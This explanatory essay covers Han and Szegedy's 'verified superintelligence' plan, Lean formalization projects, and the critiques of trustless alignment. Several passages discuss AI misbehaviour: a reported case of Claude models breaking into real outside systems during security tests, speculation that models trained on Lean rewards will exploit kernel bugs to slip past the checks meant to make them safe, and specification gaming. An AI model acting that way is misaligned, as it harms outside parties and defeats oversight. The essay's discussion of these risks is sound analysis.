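# Jesse Michael Han and Christian Szegedy on verified superintelligence

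## Who Han and Szegedy are and how they came to work together

Jesse Michael Han and Christian Szegedy are AI researchers with doctorates in mathematics. They share a plan for making very capable AI trustworthy, which is to have it express its results in a language so precise that an ordinary computer program could check them for correctness. Han calls this goal "verified superintelligence". They announced their partnership in June 2025, when Han was running Morph Labs, a start-up that sells cloud computing for AI agents. Both then moved to Math, Inc., a company whose AI turns written mathematics into machine-checked proofs.

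Han announced at the AI Engineer World's Fair, an industry conference, that Szegedy was joining Morph Labs as chief scientist to build a verified superintelligence. Most of the twenty-minute talk, *The infrastructure for the singularity* (Han, 2025), was about Morph's product, Infinibranch, which copies a whole running virtual machine in a fraction of a second. An agent can then try several continuations from one starting point and abandon the ones that fail. Near the end, Han turned to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Han traced that problem to the insufficiencies of natural language and proposed a new computational language that could carry guarantees of correctness. A verified superintelligence would think for very long stretches, use formal verification software to examine and improve its own reasoning, and produce outputs that an algorithm can check.

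Han called Szegedy "perhaps the best person in the world" for the job. He cited Szegedy's credentials, which included co-founding Elon Musk's AI company xAI, leading work on code reasoning for its Grok 3 model, and contributing to two of the best-known results in deep learning. But Han put most emphasis on the almost ten years Szegedy had spent working on the overlap between verification, symbolic reasoning and language models. Han also said the demonstrations in the talk ran on early versions of Magi One, a new model that Morph planned to release in early 2026. In one demonstration, agents raced to start a server. In another, an agent playing chess consulted a deliberately weak chess engine, which served as its "verifier". None of the demonstrations involved a formal proof, so the talk presented the verified part of the project only as a plan.

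### Formal proof, Lean and autoformalization

Mathematicians write proofs for other mathematicians, so they skip steps that a trained reader can fill in, and referees judge whether the gaps are harmless. A formal proof includes every step, written in a precise computer language, and a program checks each one. In all of Han's and Szegedy's recent projects that language is Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. Leo de Moura created Lean, and Lorica (2026) interviewed him about AI-written software in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*

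Take a theorem from school: the sum of two even numbers is even. In words, the proof is that if m is twice some number a, and n is twice some number b, then m + n is twice a + b. In Lean it looks like this:

```lean
theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat)
    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
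```

The first three lines, up to the sign `:=`, are the statement. They introduce two natural numbers, assume that each is twice something (the symbol ∃ means "there exists"), and state that the sum is also twice something. The remaining lines are the proof. Two of them name the numbers a and b, and the last gives a + b as the required c and leaves the arithmetic to `omega`, a procedure built into Lean. A small core program then checks the result, and a wrong step would fail whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof.

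The statement is the specification, the formal account of what the proof is supposed to establish. Lean cannot check whether it matches what the author had in mind, so somebody still has to read it. If the third line had read `∃ c, m + n = c`, Lean would accept a proof of it, but the theorem would assert only that the sum of two numbers is a number.

The example needs only arithmetic that comes with Lean. Research mathematics needs thousands of earlier definitions and theorems, which volunteers have collected in a shared library, Mathlib. *A new dawn*, Math, Inc.'s unsigned manifesto, estimates that Mathlib holds the equivalent of fifty textbooks and looks forward to a library a hundred times larger. For a big theorem, mathematicians usually begin with a blueprint, a detailed written plan that splits the proof into small lemmas and shows how they depend on each other. People or programs can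 then formalize the lemmas separately. A good blueprint contains much of the hard thinking, so an AI system that starts from one has much less of it left to do.

Autoformalization is the translation of ordinary written mathematics into formal statements and proofs by an AI system. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the word covers two tasks, one much harder than the other. In the easier task, people have already stated the theorem correctly in Lean, and the AI needs only to produce some proof that Lean accepts without extra axioms or `sorry`, a keyword that stands in for a missing proof. In the harder task, the AI translates a whole paper or book, including its definitions and statements, and has to preserve the meaning throughout. Success at the easier task shows that the theorem is true but not that the written proof was right, since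 the AI may have found a different argument.

Both tasks have recently become far more practical. In April 2026, the mathematician Scott Armstrong and Julia Kempe finished formalizing a body of theory on differential equations. Armstrong did not then expect to be formalizing his own research papers by the end of the year. By October, Armstrong (2026) reported in *Autoformalization is now very easy* that he and his collaborators had formalized a classic theorem on the equations of fluid flow in about 48 hours, using 414,000 lines of Lean. Nearly everything Han and Szegedy published before 2025 comes from a time when a few dozen lines were a respectable result for a machine.

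### Han: from set theory to Morph Labs

Han earned his doctorate at the University of Pittsburgh under Thomas Hales, according to AI Engineer's speaker biography, *Jesse Han*. In 1998 Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. The referees could not fully certify the proof, and Hales then led a project of many years to check all of it by computer.

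Han's first large formal proof, which he wrote by hand with Floris van Doorn, concerned the continuum hypothesis. The hypothesis holds that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel showed that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they cannot prove it. Han and van Doorn proved both results in Lean. The mathematics is delicate because it is about what the axioms can and cannot prove, and the formalization had to encode the axioms and the notion of proof as objects inside Lean.

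At OpenAI, Han worked on neural theorem proving, in which a language model suggests the next step of a proof and a proof checker accepts or rejects it. Training data was the bottleneck, because people had written few formal proofs. Han and colleagues extracted more data from the existing proofs with a method they called proof artifact co-training. Every finished Lean proof has a low-level record that is much more detailed than the proof as written. The researchers turned these records into many small prediction exercises, such as guessing which lemma belongs at a given point, and trained the model on them alongside its main task. The share of test theorems it proved rose from about 32% to 48%. Han also co-created miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 olympiad-level math problems stated in several proof languages so that researchers could compare rival systems. Both are now mainly of historical interest,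 and by 2025 provers could solve nearly all of miniF2F.

Han's published work in this area begins with the co-training paper, which Stanislas Polu co-authored. Some accounts credit Han with earlier work. In *Why We Invested in Math Inc*, an investor's post, Dahme names Han as the developer of GPT-f, OpenAI's first language-model prover, and as a co-author of its founding paper. But that paper, from 2020, lists only Polu and Ilya Sutskever as authors.

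Han then co-founded Multi AI and founded Morph Labs. In 2023 Morph released Morph Prover, an open conversational assistant for Lean. Han acknowledged that it made up lemmas and confused versions of the language. Morph's cloud business came later, so Han's turn to verified superintelligence in June 2025 was a return to an old subject.

### Szegedy: from image recognition to autoformalization

Szegedy grew up in Hungary. In *Quo Vadis, Mathematics?* (2026), he writes that he attended a specialized school class with eight hours of mathematics a week, spent his youth largely on competition problems, and "never came close to" the national olympiad team. He earned a doctorate in applied mathematics from the University of Bonn, according to 新智元's *数学要“毕业”了，xAI联创宣判* (2026), a Chinese profile. He worked on mathematical methods for chip design, according to TWIML AI's *Christian Szegedy*, before spending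 more than twelve years at Google.

Szegedy did his work on batch normalization and adversarial examples with others, as the notes published with Han's talk make clear, although Han said on stage that Szegedy "invented" both. Szegedy and Sergey Ioffe introduced batch normalization in 2015. It speeds up training by rescaling the signals inside a neural network. In a 2013 paper on adversarial examples, Szegedy, Wojciech Zaremba, Ilya Sutskever, Joan Bruna, Dumitru Erhan, Ian Goodfellow and Rob Fergus showed that a change to an image too slight for a person to notice can make a network misclassify it.

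Szegedy's work on mathematics started in 2016 with DeepMath, a project with Geoffrey Irving, François Chollet, Josef Urban and others. An automatic prover working on a new conjecture has tens of thousands of earlier theorems to draw on, too many to use at once. The DeepMath team trained neural networks to pick out the theorems likely to help, while a conventional prover still did the proving. TWIML AI calls this the first demonstration that large neural networks were useful for theorem proving at scale.

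"A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence", which Szegedy published alone in 2020, was much more ambitious. It is a position paper with no new experiments. Szegedy argued that a machine inventing its own theorems would have no good way to tell interesting mathematics from trivia, whereas the human literature contains an enormous number of problems that people already thought worth solving. Almost none of that literature is formal, but a system that learned to read and formalize it could use it to train general reasoning. Szegedy expected this to benefit software as well as mathematics. He proposed a translator and a prover that would improve together. The translator would turn a passage, perhaps from an image of the page, into an approximate numerical representation of its formal meaning, and the prover would search for exact formal statements close to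 that representation.

Two years later, the translation step turned out to need a much simpler system. In "Autoformalization with Large Language Models" (2022), Yuhuai Wu, Szegedy and five colleagues showed general-purpose language models a few competition problems paired with formal versions in the proof language Isabelle, then asked them to translate more. The best model translated 38 of 150 problems (25.3%) perfectly, which was surprising because the models had seen hardly any such pairs in training. The team then translated several thousand more problems, ran an existing neural prover on them, and trained the prover on the proofs it found. This raised the prover's score on Han's benchmark, miniF2F, from 29.6% to 35.2%.

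The training helped even though three in four translations were wrong, because a valid proof of a mistranslated statement is still valid, and a prover can learn from it. Faithful translation is essential only when somebody wants to know whether a particular piece of human mathematics is correct.

Yuhuai (Tony) Wu was also one of Han's co-authors on proof artifact co-training. Han's and Szegedy's research had therefore been linked by a benchmark and a shared collaborator for some years before 2025, although it is not clear when the two men first met. Wu and Szegedy were both among the twelve founders of xAI in 2023. Szegedy left in February 2025, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). He left to work on formal mathematics, according to The Information Bottleneck's *Inside xAI, and the Bet on AI Math* (2026), a podcast on which he was the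 guest.

### From Morph Labs to Math, Inc.

The Morph Labs arrangement changed within months. On 2 September, TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025) still introduced Szegedy as Morph's chief scientist. On 18 September, Han and Jared Duker Lichtman, a number theorist at Stanford, spoke to a number theory seminar at MIT under the name of Math, Inc. Their talk, *Gauss* (Lichtman and Han, 2025), was about the new company's formalization agent of the same name.

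Math, Inc. came out of Morph Labs. The best evidence is a December 2025 podcast, The Flip Side's *Chris Szegedy on Co-Founding xAI with Elon Musk*, which has a segment on why Szegedy "spun out of Morph Labs" to start the company. The show notes call him both chief scientist at Morph Labs and founder of Math, Inc. AI Engineer's biography describes Han as the company's co-founder and chief executive. The two men probably founded it together, which would fit both descriptions, but neither description comes from a company document. *A new dawn* doesn't name the founders. It is also unclear whether Lichtman counts as a founder and whether Morph Labs kept a stake.

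People close to Math, Inc. treat its work as continuous with that of Morph Labs. Dahme's list of Math, Inc.'s achievements begins with a June 2025 formalization that was a Morph Labs project. In the same post, Dahme argues that the team "literally created this field" and then profiles Han and Lichtman without mentioning Szegedy, which is strange if Szegedy held a leading position at the time.

The evidence that Han is chief executive in late 2026 is reasonably strong. His AI Engineer biography is undated, but it covers Gauss's work on sphere packing in 24 dimensions, so it dates from 2026. Dahme also calls him chief executive.

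Szegedy's current position is unclear. He seems to have been at Math, Inc. in May 2026, when The Information Bottleneck described him as "now at Math Inc" without giving a title. Yet AletheAI's *Leadership* lists him as co-founder and chief executive of that start-up, alongside the physicist Michael R. Douglas. AletheAI plans to build libraries of machine-verified mathematics, which is close to Math, Inc.'s business. Its site is undated but cannot be very old, because it mentions Douglas's part in a Simons Foundation research collaboration that began in 2025. Szegedy may have left Math, Inc. after May, may hold both positions, or may have lent his name to a venture that has not really started. The October 2026 profile by 新智元 does not settle the question, since it identifies him only as a co-founder of xAI.

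## The argument for verified superintelligence and the objections to it

The case for verified superintelligence begins with a criticism of how companies train reasoning models. A company gives the model a problem, compares its final answer with the known one, and reinforces the reasoning when the two match. This method requires answer keys for math exercises and test cases for programming exercises. In a mid-2025 post, *Verified Superintelligence*, Morph Labs wrote that models trained this way "have hit a fundamental wall", because they improve only on problems whose answers somebody already knows. Most of the argument can stand even if the models had not hit such a wall.

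The second step replaces the answer key with a proof checker. The trainer gives the model a statement in Lean, the model attempts a proof, and Lean accepts or rejects it. The result is a verifiable reward, meaning a training signal from an automatic check. Math, Inc.'s manifesto likewise calls verified proofs "clear reward signals". Nobody needs to have solved the problem beforehand, and the trainer doesn't even need to know whether the statement is true, since the model can also try to prove its negation. The check is also stricter than an answer key because Lean examines every step, whereas a model can match an answer key through bad reasoning.

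The problems would come from formalizing the existing literature, as Szegedy proposed in 2020. TWIML AI's summary of a September 2025 interview with Szegedy describes autoformalization as a source of the high-quality data needed for models that surpass human scientists in specialized domains. Math, Inc. wants the resulting library to serve as a training environment, where agents would earn rewards for theorems that connect to many others and for definitions that shorten what is already there. This partly answers Szegedy's old worry that a machine inventing its own theorems cannot tell interesting mathematics from trivia. But connectedness is a crude measure, because some of the most heavily used facts in any library are trivial ones about addition.

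A system trained like this produces proofs, which anyone can check. Han made this point in his June 2025 talk. That month Morph also announced Trinity, its autoformalization system. In *Trinity*, a mailing list post, Shkotin (2025) quoted the announcement that the system would yield mathematical knowledge "that requires no trust in the AI system itself".

Morph then extended the claim from mathematics to safety, arguing that if people can validate every output independently, safety does not depend on trusting how the system was trained or designed. Morph called this "trustless alignment". This claim is much larger than the earlier ones, because checking proofs in Lean can make a model better at proofs whatever else the model does, but it can make the model safe only if everything harmful the model might do has to go through such a check.

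### What Han, Szegedy and Math, Inc. each emphasize

In the talk, Han credited Wittgenstein with seeing that the problem was fundamentally one of language. Han described a "Faustian bargain" in which natural language gave models its insufficiencies along with their abilities. The claim that these insufficiencies explain every alignment problem seems too strong. Vague instructions do cause failures, and a formal language would remove the vagueness. But a system can understand a clear instruction and not follow it, and a person can clearly ask for the wrong thing.

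Han opened the talk with a theme missing from the companies' texts. He suggested that AI has begun to develop sapience and "arguably personhood", and asked what would follow if people had more empathy for machines. He presented Infinibranch, Morph's product for copying virtual machines, partly as a kindness to them, since it lets a machine undo its mistakes. None of the demonstrations bears on whether machines are persons. Han also did not connect the idea to trustless alignment, and the two fit together awkwardly, because someone who took a machine for a person would presumably want some relationship with it beyond checking everything it produced.

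According to TWIML AI's summary, Szegedy emphasizes that informal reasoning is open to error and subversion. The danger of subversion recalls his early work on adversarial examples. A written argument can mislead a reader or another model much as an altered image misleads a network, but a proof checker's result doesn't depend on how persuasive a proof sounds. Szegedy also hopes that AI will help humanity understand itself, which makes AI more of an instrument than it is for Han, who sees it as an "other" to whom people must relate.

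According to The Information Bottleneck, by May 2026 Szegedy wanted a machine-checkable layer under all reasoning, with proofs that nobody has to read. The same summary reports that he distrusts humanity more than he distrusts AI. If he is right about humanity, formal proof is of limited help, because a checker works equally well for anyone who writes the specification.

Math, Inc.'s manifesto is the most optimistic of these texts. Industry and national security agencies already verify some critical software, and the company expects verification to extend to distributed systems, simulations of cells and superintelligence itself. People cannot understand such systems as wholes, but they can reuse a verified part without studying its insides, much as a mathematician can use a theorem without rereading its proof. The manifesto goes from this to "superintelligence aligned by default" in a single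 sentence, and the only mechanism it offers is the verified parts. It also lists protein folding among the problems that pure logic can settle. A proof can establish what follows from a physical model of a protein, but only experiments can show that the protein behaves like the model.

### The specification problem

Suppose a company asks an AI for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and its specification requires only that the output be in order. This program satisfies it:

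```lean
def badSort (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem badSort_inOrder (xs : List Nat) :
    (badSort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

The program ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order, so Lean accepts the one-line proof. Lean has worked correctly, but the company forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. With that condition added, only the sorted list passes, but a program that took a thousand years to produce it would still pass.

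The server race in Han's talk is a milder case. The winner was the first agent whose server accepted a connection on a certain port, so a server that answered every request with nonsense could have won. According to AI Engineer's notes on the talk, this test checks connectivity, not whether the application works.

*The Mathematicians Who Bet Their Careers on a Microsoft Side Project*, an essay about Lean, compares this gap to the alignment problem, in which a system follows the letter of an instruction but not its spirit. The comparison seems right, and it suggests that formal verification moves much of the alignment problem into the specification without solving it.

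The move can still be very useful, because a specification is often far shorter than the thing it governs, and people can argue about it before anything runs. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, but the formal proof that Anthropic announced in September 2026 has 13 million lines, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Most software is harder to specify so briefly. A full specification of a web browser might be about as long as the browser, and nobody knows how to begin one for "give this patient good advice". Nobody can write down in Lean which arrangements of pixels show a cat, either. Szegedy has discussed these limits in an interview with The Flip Side, which lists a segment on the difficulty of formalizing concepts like "cat detection".

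Math, Inc. answers this objection in its manifesto by requiring every solution to pass both verification, which means logical adherence to a formal specification, and validation, which means conformance to the informal constraints of the task. The empty-list program would pass verification and fail validation. This distinction is right, but it leaves open what would do the validating. Lean cannot, because the constraints are informal. The manifesto says the systems will "continuously verify and validate themselves".

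People could check a specification by reading it, which works well when it is short, but somebody still has to do it. According to Morph Labs' *The abc conjecture almost always*, Trinity wrote both the formal statements and the proofs in its first big project, working from a blueprint that people supplied. Anyone relying on the theorem must therefore check that Trinity stated it correctly. Tests also help. Running the bad sorting program once on the list 3, 1, 2 would show that it is wrong, though tests cover only the cases that somebody thinks to try.

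Another method is to write two specifications independently and prove in Lean that they agree. CLEVER, a 2025 benchmark of 161 programming problems, grades AI-written specifications against hidden reference versions. This comparison requires a good specification to exist already. The only method that extends to every task is having another AI model judge whether the result fits what people wanted. Safety then depends on a neural network's informal reasoning, which Szegedy hoped to avoid.

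Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in ordinary mathematical prose. They rank problems by roughly how many successive limits a procedure must take to reach the answer. The halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop, needs one, but no finite number is enough to resolve ambiguity in prose. This result counts against the manifesto's promise that systems will validate themselves in a "guaranteed manner". It does not show that validation will usually fail, because it concerns all possible texts and mathematicians resolve most ambiguities without difficulty. Bastounis and colleagues also compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with the Lean proof released alongside it. They found that the two did not correspond, so the Lean proof does not certify the written one.

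### Boxing and alignment

Quinn Dougherty, who writes a newsletter on formal methods and AI safety, made a different objection soon after Morph's post appeared. Dougherty argued that trustless alignment is really boxing, which means policing the boundary between an AI and the world, whereas alignment makes such policing unnecessary. A box can hold a system with any goals, so safety depends on the box having no gaps. Dougherty joked that the distinction might interest only people who spend too long on AI safety forums, and was unsure how much it matters.

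The best reply accepts that this is boxing. *Proofs, Not Prayers*, a short public letter, openly favors boxing AI with formal methods and calls the approach "scalable formal oversight". An old worry about boxing was that a clever system would persuade its human guard to let it out, but persuasion has no effect on Lean, which checks the proofs. As long as only proofs of statements that people chose leave the box, the system's motives don't affect whether the theorems are true, and a mathematician who wants only theorems needs little more.

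This reply is weaker for other uses. A correct result can be harmful. For example, a valid proof that a popular cipher has a weakness would pass every check. And most customers want agents that send messages, change files and use the internet. These agents output actions, so there may be no theorem to check.

Some events of 2026 illustrate the difficulty. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A proof that the models' code worked as intended would not have helped, because the code did work as intended. A proof about the models' surroundings might have helped, by showing that the network settings allowed no route to the outside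 or that a monitor would block every action not on an approved list. *Proofs, Not Prayers* suggests monitors of this kind, with formal rules about what an agent may access.

But such a proof is about a description of the network, and someone must check that the description matches the real settings. In these incidents, the models had been told false things about their surroundings. Anthropic also judged that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It is hard to imagine a specification for giving such evidence its proper weight. Han's reversible machines would not have undone the damage either. According to the notes on his talk, restoring a saved machine reverses changes inside it, but not requests it has already sent to an outside service.

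### Proving outputs correct and proving systems safe

Han and Szegedy want proofs about what an AI produces. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro asked for proofs about the AI system itself, including the hardware it runs on. Chips would run only code that came with a proof that it met safety requirements set by people. This plan covers actions as well as theorems, so it could in principle deal with an agent that breaks into a network. It is also much harder to carry out, because proving that an action is safe requires a formal account of harm and of the world in which the action takes place.

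Szegedy has also supported this larger program. He co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) with Tegmark, Omohundro and others. Its framework combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification according to the model. Szegedy's idea of safety is therefore probably broader than Morph's slogan, though Han's talk contains nothing similar.

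Tegmark has since described a plan much closer to Han and Szegedy's. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, he calls it "vericoding". A person writes the specification, an AI writes both the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a small checker confirms the proof. Tegmark goes further than Han and Szegedy by conjecturing that smarter networks will be able to turn a larger share of what they have learned into ordinary code. People could then run the verified program without the network. If the conjecture is false, the most important knowledge may remain in the network, where proofs are hardest to obtain.

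Other researchers are looking for a middle course. In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) propose that AI outputs carry machine-checkable certificates of compliance. They present these as a complement to existing explainable AI methods, which give people readable accounts of what a model did. Researchers at the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) plan to study whether such guarantees still hold when people combine components into larger systems. They may not, since one component might be provably safe if it receives distances in meters, while another provably reports correct distances in feet. Math, Inc.'s hope of building very large systems from verified parts therefore depends on specifying the connections between the parts as carefully as the parts themselves.

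### How far Lean can be trusted

All these plans assume that the proof checker accepts only valid proofs. Thomas Hales, who supervised Han's doctorate, examined that assumption in his October 2026 guide for mathematicians. He values mathematics above all for its consistency and "unparalleled reliability", so he holds Lean to a high standard.

Hales begins with the logic behind Lean, a form of type theory that guards against paradoxes such as Russell's set of all sets that are not members of themselves. In type theory, trying to define such a set is a syntax error. Hales cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner showing that standard set theory can be translated into this kind of type theory. A version of the type theory can also be translated into set theory extended with inaccessible cardinals, which are infinities so large that the standard axioms cannot prove they exist. Doubting Lean's logic therefore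 means doubting something close to ordinary set theory, which few mathematicians do.

Bugs in the software are a more practical concern. Lean has a small core program, the kernel, that rechecks whatever the rest of the system produces, so only the kernel has to be right. Programmers have also written independent kernels. In their slides, Lean's developers list several in different programming languages and explain that disagreement between two kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone (Lean, 2026).

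In the summer of 2026 people found several bugs in Lean. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel and an older version of an independent checker accepted it, but it was bogus and exploited an error in the kernel. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "false", from which any statement follows. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, says the developers issued a fix within an hour of that report. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a flaw outside the kernel that let a nonsensical proof through. A newer version of Lean corrects the flaw.

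These bugs matter more for verified superintelligence than for ordinary mathematics. A mathematician who makes a mistake is very unlikely to hit a kernel bug that hides it. But the plan also uses Lean as the reward in training, which favors anything that makes Lean accept a proof, including exploiting a bug. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two people bet on whether models will learn to do this. The one who expects it argues that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat, and thinks it may already have happened with Lean. A model that had learned such an exploit could also use it to get past the check that is supposed to make it safe. A sensible precaution would be to train against one kernel and accept results only after other kernels had checked them.

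People who use AI-written proofs also have work to do. About 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that such code is an important signal, but that readers should test it further when an AI wrote it. By November nobody had done so systematically for OpenAI's papers. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but considers this "basically an appeal to authority" because, in his view, a person does not know that a theorem is true until they have studied it and convinced themselves. Huxiu's *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么？* (2026), a Chinese article on Hales's guide and the mathematician Terence Tao, reports a related fear that people will lose the ability to judge for themselves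 whether a proof is sound.

By that standard, "trustless" is the wrong word, because someone who relies on a checked proof still trusts the kernel and whoever read the specification. The kernel and the specification are both much easier to inspect than a neural network.

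## What their systems have formalized

Between June 2025 and early 2026, Morph Labs and then Math, Inc. announced three large formalizations. Mathematicians had already proved the theorems, so the projects tested whether an AI system can translate a proof. People helped with each one, and much of the debate about the results is over how much that help mattered.

### Trinity and the abc conjecture

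The abc conjecture is about sums a + b = c in which the three whole numbers share no common factor. Take the distinct primes that divide a, b or c and multiply them together. The product is usually larger than c. For 2 + 7 = 9, the primes are 2, 3 and 7, and their product is 42. But 1 + 8 = 9 is an exception. The number 8 is 2 × 2 × 2 and 9 is 3 × 3, so the only primes are 2 and 3, and their product is only 6. Infinitely many sums are exceptions in this loose sense, so the conjecture sets a slightly lower bar: the product must be less than c^(1−ε), where ε is a small positive number. For any fixed ε, the conjecture allows only finitely many exceptions. (With ε = 0.01 the bar for c = 9 is about 8.8, so 1 + 8 = 9 still counts.)

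In June 2025 Morph's system, Trinity, formalized a much weaker theorem, due to the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, that exceptions are rare. Among sums with no number above N, at most a constant times N^(2/3) are exceptions. If N is a million, N^(2/3) is 10,000, while there are about 300 billion such sums. The formalization took about 3,500 lines of Lean.

Morph Labs called the result "completely machine-generated", which is true of the Lean code. Bhavik Mehta, a mathematician who presented related work at the same meeting, confirmed that Morph had published exactly what the model produced, including its comments, overlong lines and unused assumptions. But the human-written blueprint had already split the proof into 67 steps. In the Lean forum thread *Autoformalization of the probabilistic abc-conjecture*, Srinivas (2025) asked how much "Ouija boarding" had gone into it, meaning repeated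 edits until the AI happened to succeed. Another member, Eric Wieser, replied that the team had said it extended the blueprint when Trinity could not prove a lemma, which apparently did not happen often, and that people who manage human projects do the same for their contributors.

Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, understood that Jared Duker Lichtman had listed the statements, and the earlier statements each one depended on, but had not written out the proofs. If so, Trinity did much more than transcribe, though someone else had already found the steps.

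Mehta also made the most useful check of the result. He and a collaborator had written their own Lean definitions of the same concepts before any AI was involved. Mehta proved in Lean that Trinity's definitions agreed with theirs, then derived their version of the theorem from Trinity's. This is strong evidence that Trinity stated the theorem correctly, but few projects will have a second set of definitions to compare against.

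### Gauss and the prime number theorem

The prime number theorem estimates how many primes there are up to a number x. A good estimate is Li(x), the integral of 1/log t from 2 to x. For x = 1,000,000, Li(x) is about 78,627, and the true count is 78,498. The strong version of the theorem also bounds the error, usually by a constant times x·exp(−c√(log x)) for some positive c. For large x, this bound is smaller than x divided by any fixed power of log x.

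In January 2024, Terence Tao and the number theorist Alex Kontorovich set the challenge of formalizing this theorem in Lean. Their volunteers had proved a version with a weaker error bound when Math, Inc. announced in September 2025 that its agent, Gauss, had finished the strong version in three weeks. Song and Yao (2024), in *Prime Number Theorem with Remainder Term*, had already proved a theorem of the same strength in the proof language Isabelle, with the explicit value 1/3653 for c.

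Math, Inc.'s *The strong Prime Number Theorem* gives the size of the formalization as about 25,000 lines and 1,100 theorems and definitions. Gauss wrote four of the main files, and three more came from Tao and Kontorovich's project with changes. Answering questions for the company in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, Poiroux (2025) said that people wrote the blueprint, although language models drafted some of its informal proofs. When Gauss got stuck, it attributed the problem to a bad translation, too large a step, or an error in the blueprint, and a person then revised the blueprint. One lemma about an antiderivative ended up depending on a network of smaller lemmas. Adam Topaz, a mathematician on the forum, thought it "pretty generous" to call such a document high-level, because most of its lemmas were steps that a written proof would leave out.

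Bad translations can be hard to spot. Jason Rute, another forum member, made up this example:

```lean
theorem half_less_than_one : 1/2 < 1 := by norm_num
```

Lean treats these numbers as natural numbers by default, and division of natural numbers rounds down, so 1/2 is 0. The theorem therefore states only that 0 is less than 1. Poiroux confirmed that similar things had happened a few times. Gauss sometimes skipped the useless lemma and sometimes tried to build on it, and a person had to step in. Such a lemma cannot make the final theorem false, but it can waste a lot of work.

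Math, Inc. compared its three weeks with the volunteers' 18 months. Rute objected that many of the volunteers were learning Lean as they went, and that experts had probably formalized earlier versions of the theorem faster. Gauss also began with the volunteers' code. The result was impressive, but the comparison is very weak evidence of how much faster Gauss is than a person.

On the forum, Rute counted only about 30 definitions, all basic, and Filippo Nuccio found no uses of `structure` or `class`, the keywords Lean programmers use to package related ideas. A human team would normally invent such concepts to organize a project of this size, and their absence matters for Math, Inc.'s larger plans. Rute doubted that the approach would extend to Fermat's Last Theorem, and joked that Lichtman would first have to learn the proof.

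### Gauss and sphere packing

The sphere packing problem asks how much of space equal, non-overlapping spheres can fill. In eight dimensions the answer is π⁴/384, or about 25%, and an arrangement called the E8 lattice achieves it. Maryna Viazovska proved this in 2016 and won a Fields Medal in 2022. Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies had shown in 2003 that certain functions each give an upper limit on the density. Such a function must never be positive at a distance of 1 or more from the origin, and its Fourier transform must never be negative. Viazovska constructed one whose limit equals the density of E8, so no denser packing can exist. She and four colleagues soon did the same for 24 dimensions, where the best arrangement is the Leech lattice.

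Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan, then a student, started a project in March 2024 to formalize the eight-dimensional proof. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) report in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* that their team had a blueprint, about 20,000 lines of code, and a Lean statement of the main theorem when Gauss took over. Gauss completed the proof in five days. The code grew to 80,000 lines, and a later clean-up reduced it to 60,000.

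The hardest missing part concerned the two functions from which Viazovska built her own. The proof needs the Fourier transform to leave one unchanged and reverse the sign of the other. Showing this involves moving a path of integration that touches the real line, where the functions being integrated are not defined. Lean's library had no theorem for paths of that shape, so Gauss proved one. People had written the statement of the main theorem and its definitions beforehand, so nobody had to check whether the AI had stated it correctly.

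Gauss then spent two weeks formalizing the 24-dimensional sphere-packing proof. According to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing*, it started with only the original paper and searched the literature when it needed more. The two formalizations together came to about 200,000 lines, down from a peak of 500,000. The 24-dimensional formalization builds on the eight-dimensional one, but nobody gave Gauss a blueprint for it, so it is Math, Inc.'s best evidence so far that a system can formalize a research paper by itself.

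### The dispute over credit

Hariharan's team did not know that Gauss was finishing their project. Math, Inc. had contributed some smaller results in November 2025. "Then the communication stopped," Hariharan recalled in Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*. The team had intended part of the remaining work for an undergraduate's thesis.

Jeremy Avigad, who directs a US institute for computer-aided mathematics, helped the team respond. In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026), he repeated another mathematician's phrase for what had happened, "drive-by proving". One worry was that Math, Inc. would present two years of work, mostly by early-career researchers, as a success for AI alone, and a bigger one was that it would declare the project done. Nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem. The team wanted to understand the proof better and build a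 library that others could use, and a finished proof might take away everyone's reason to do so.

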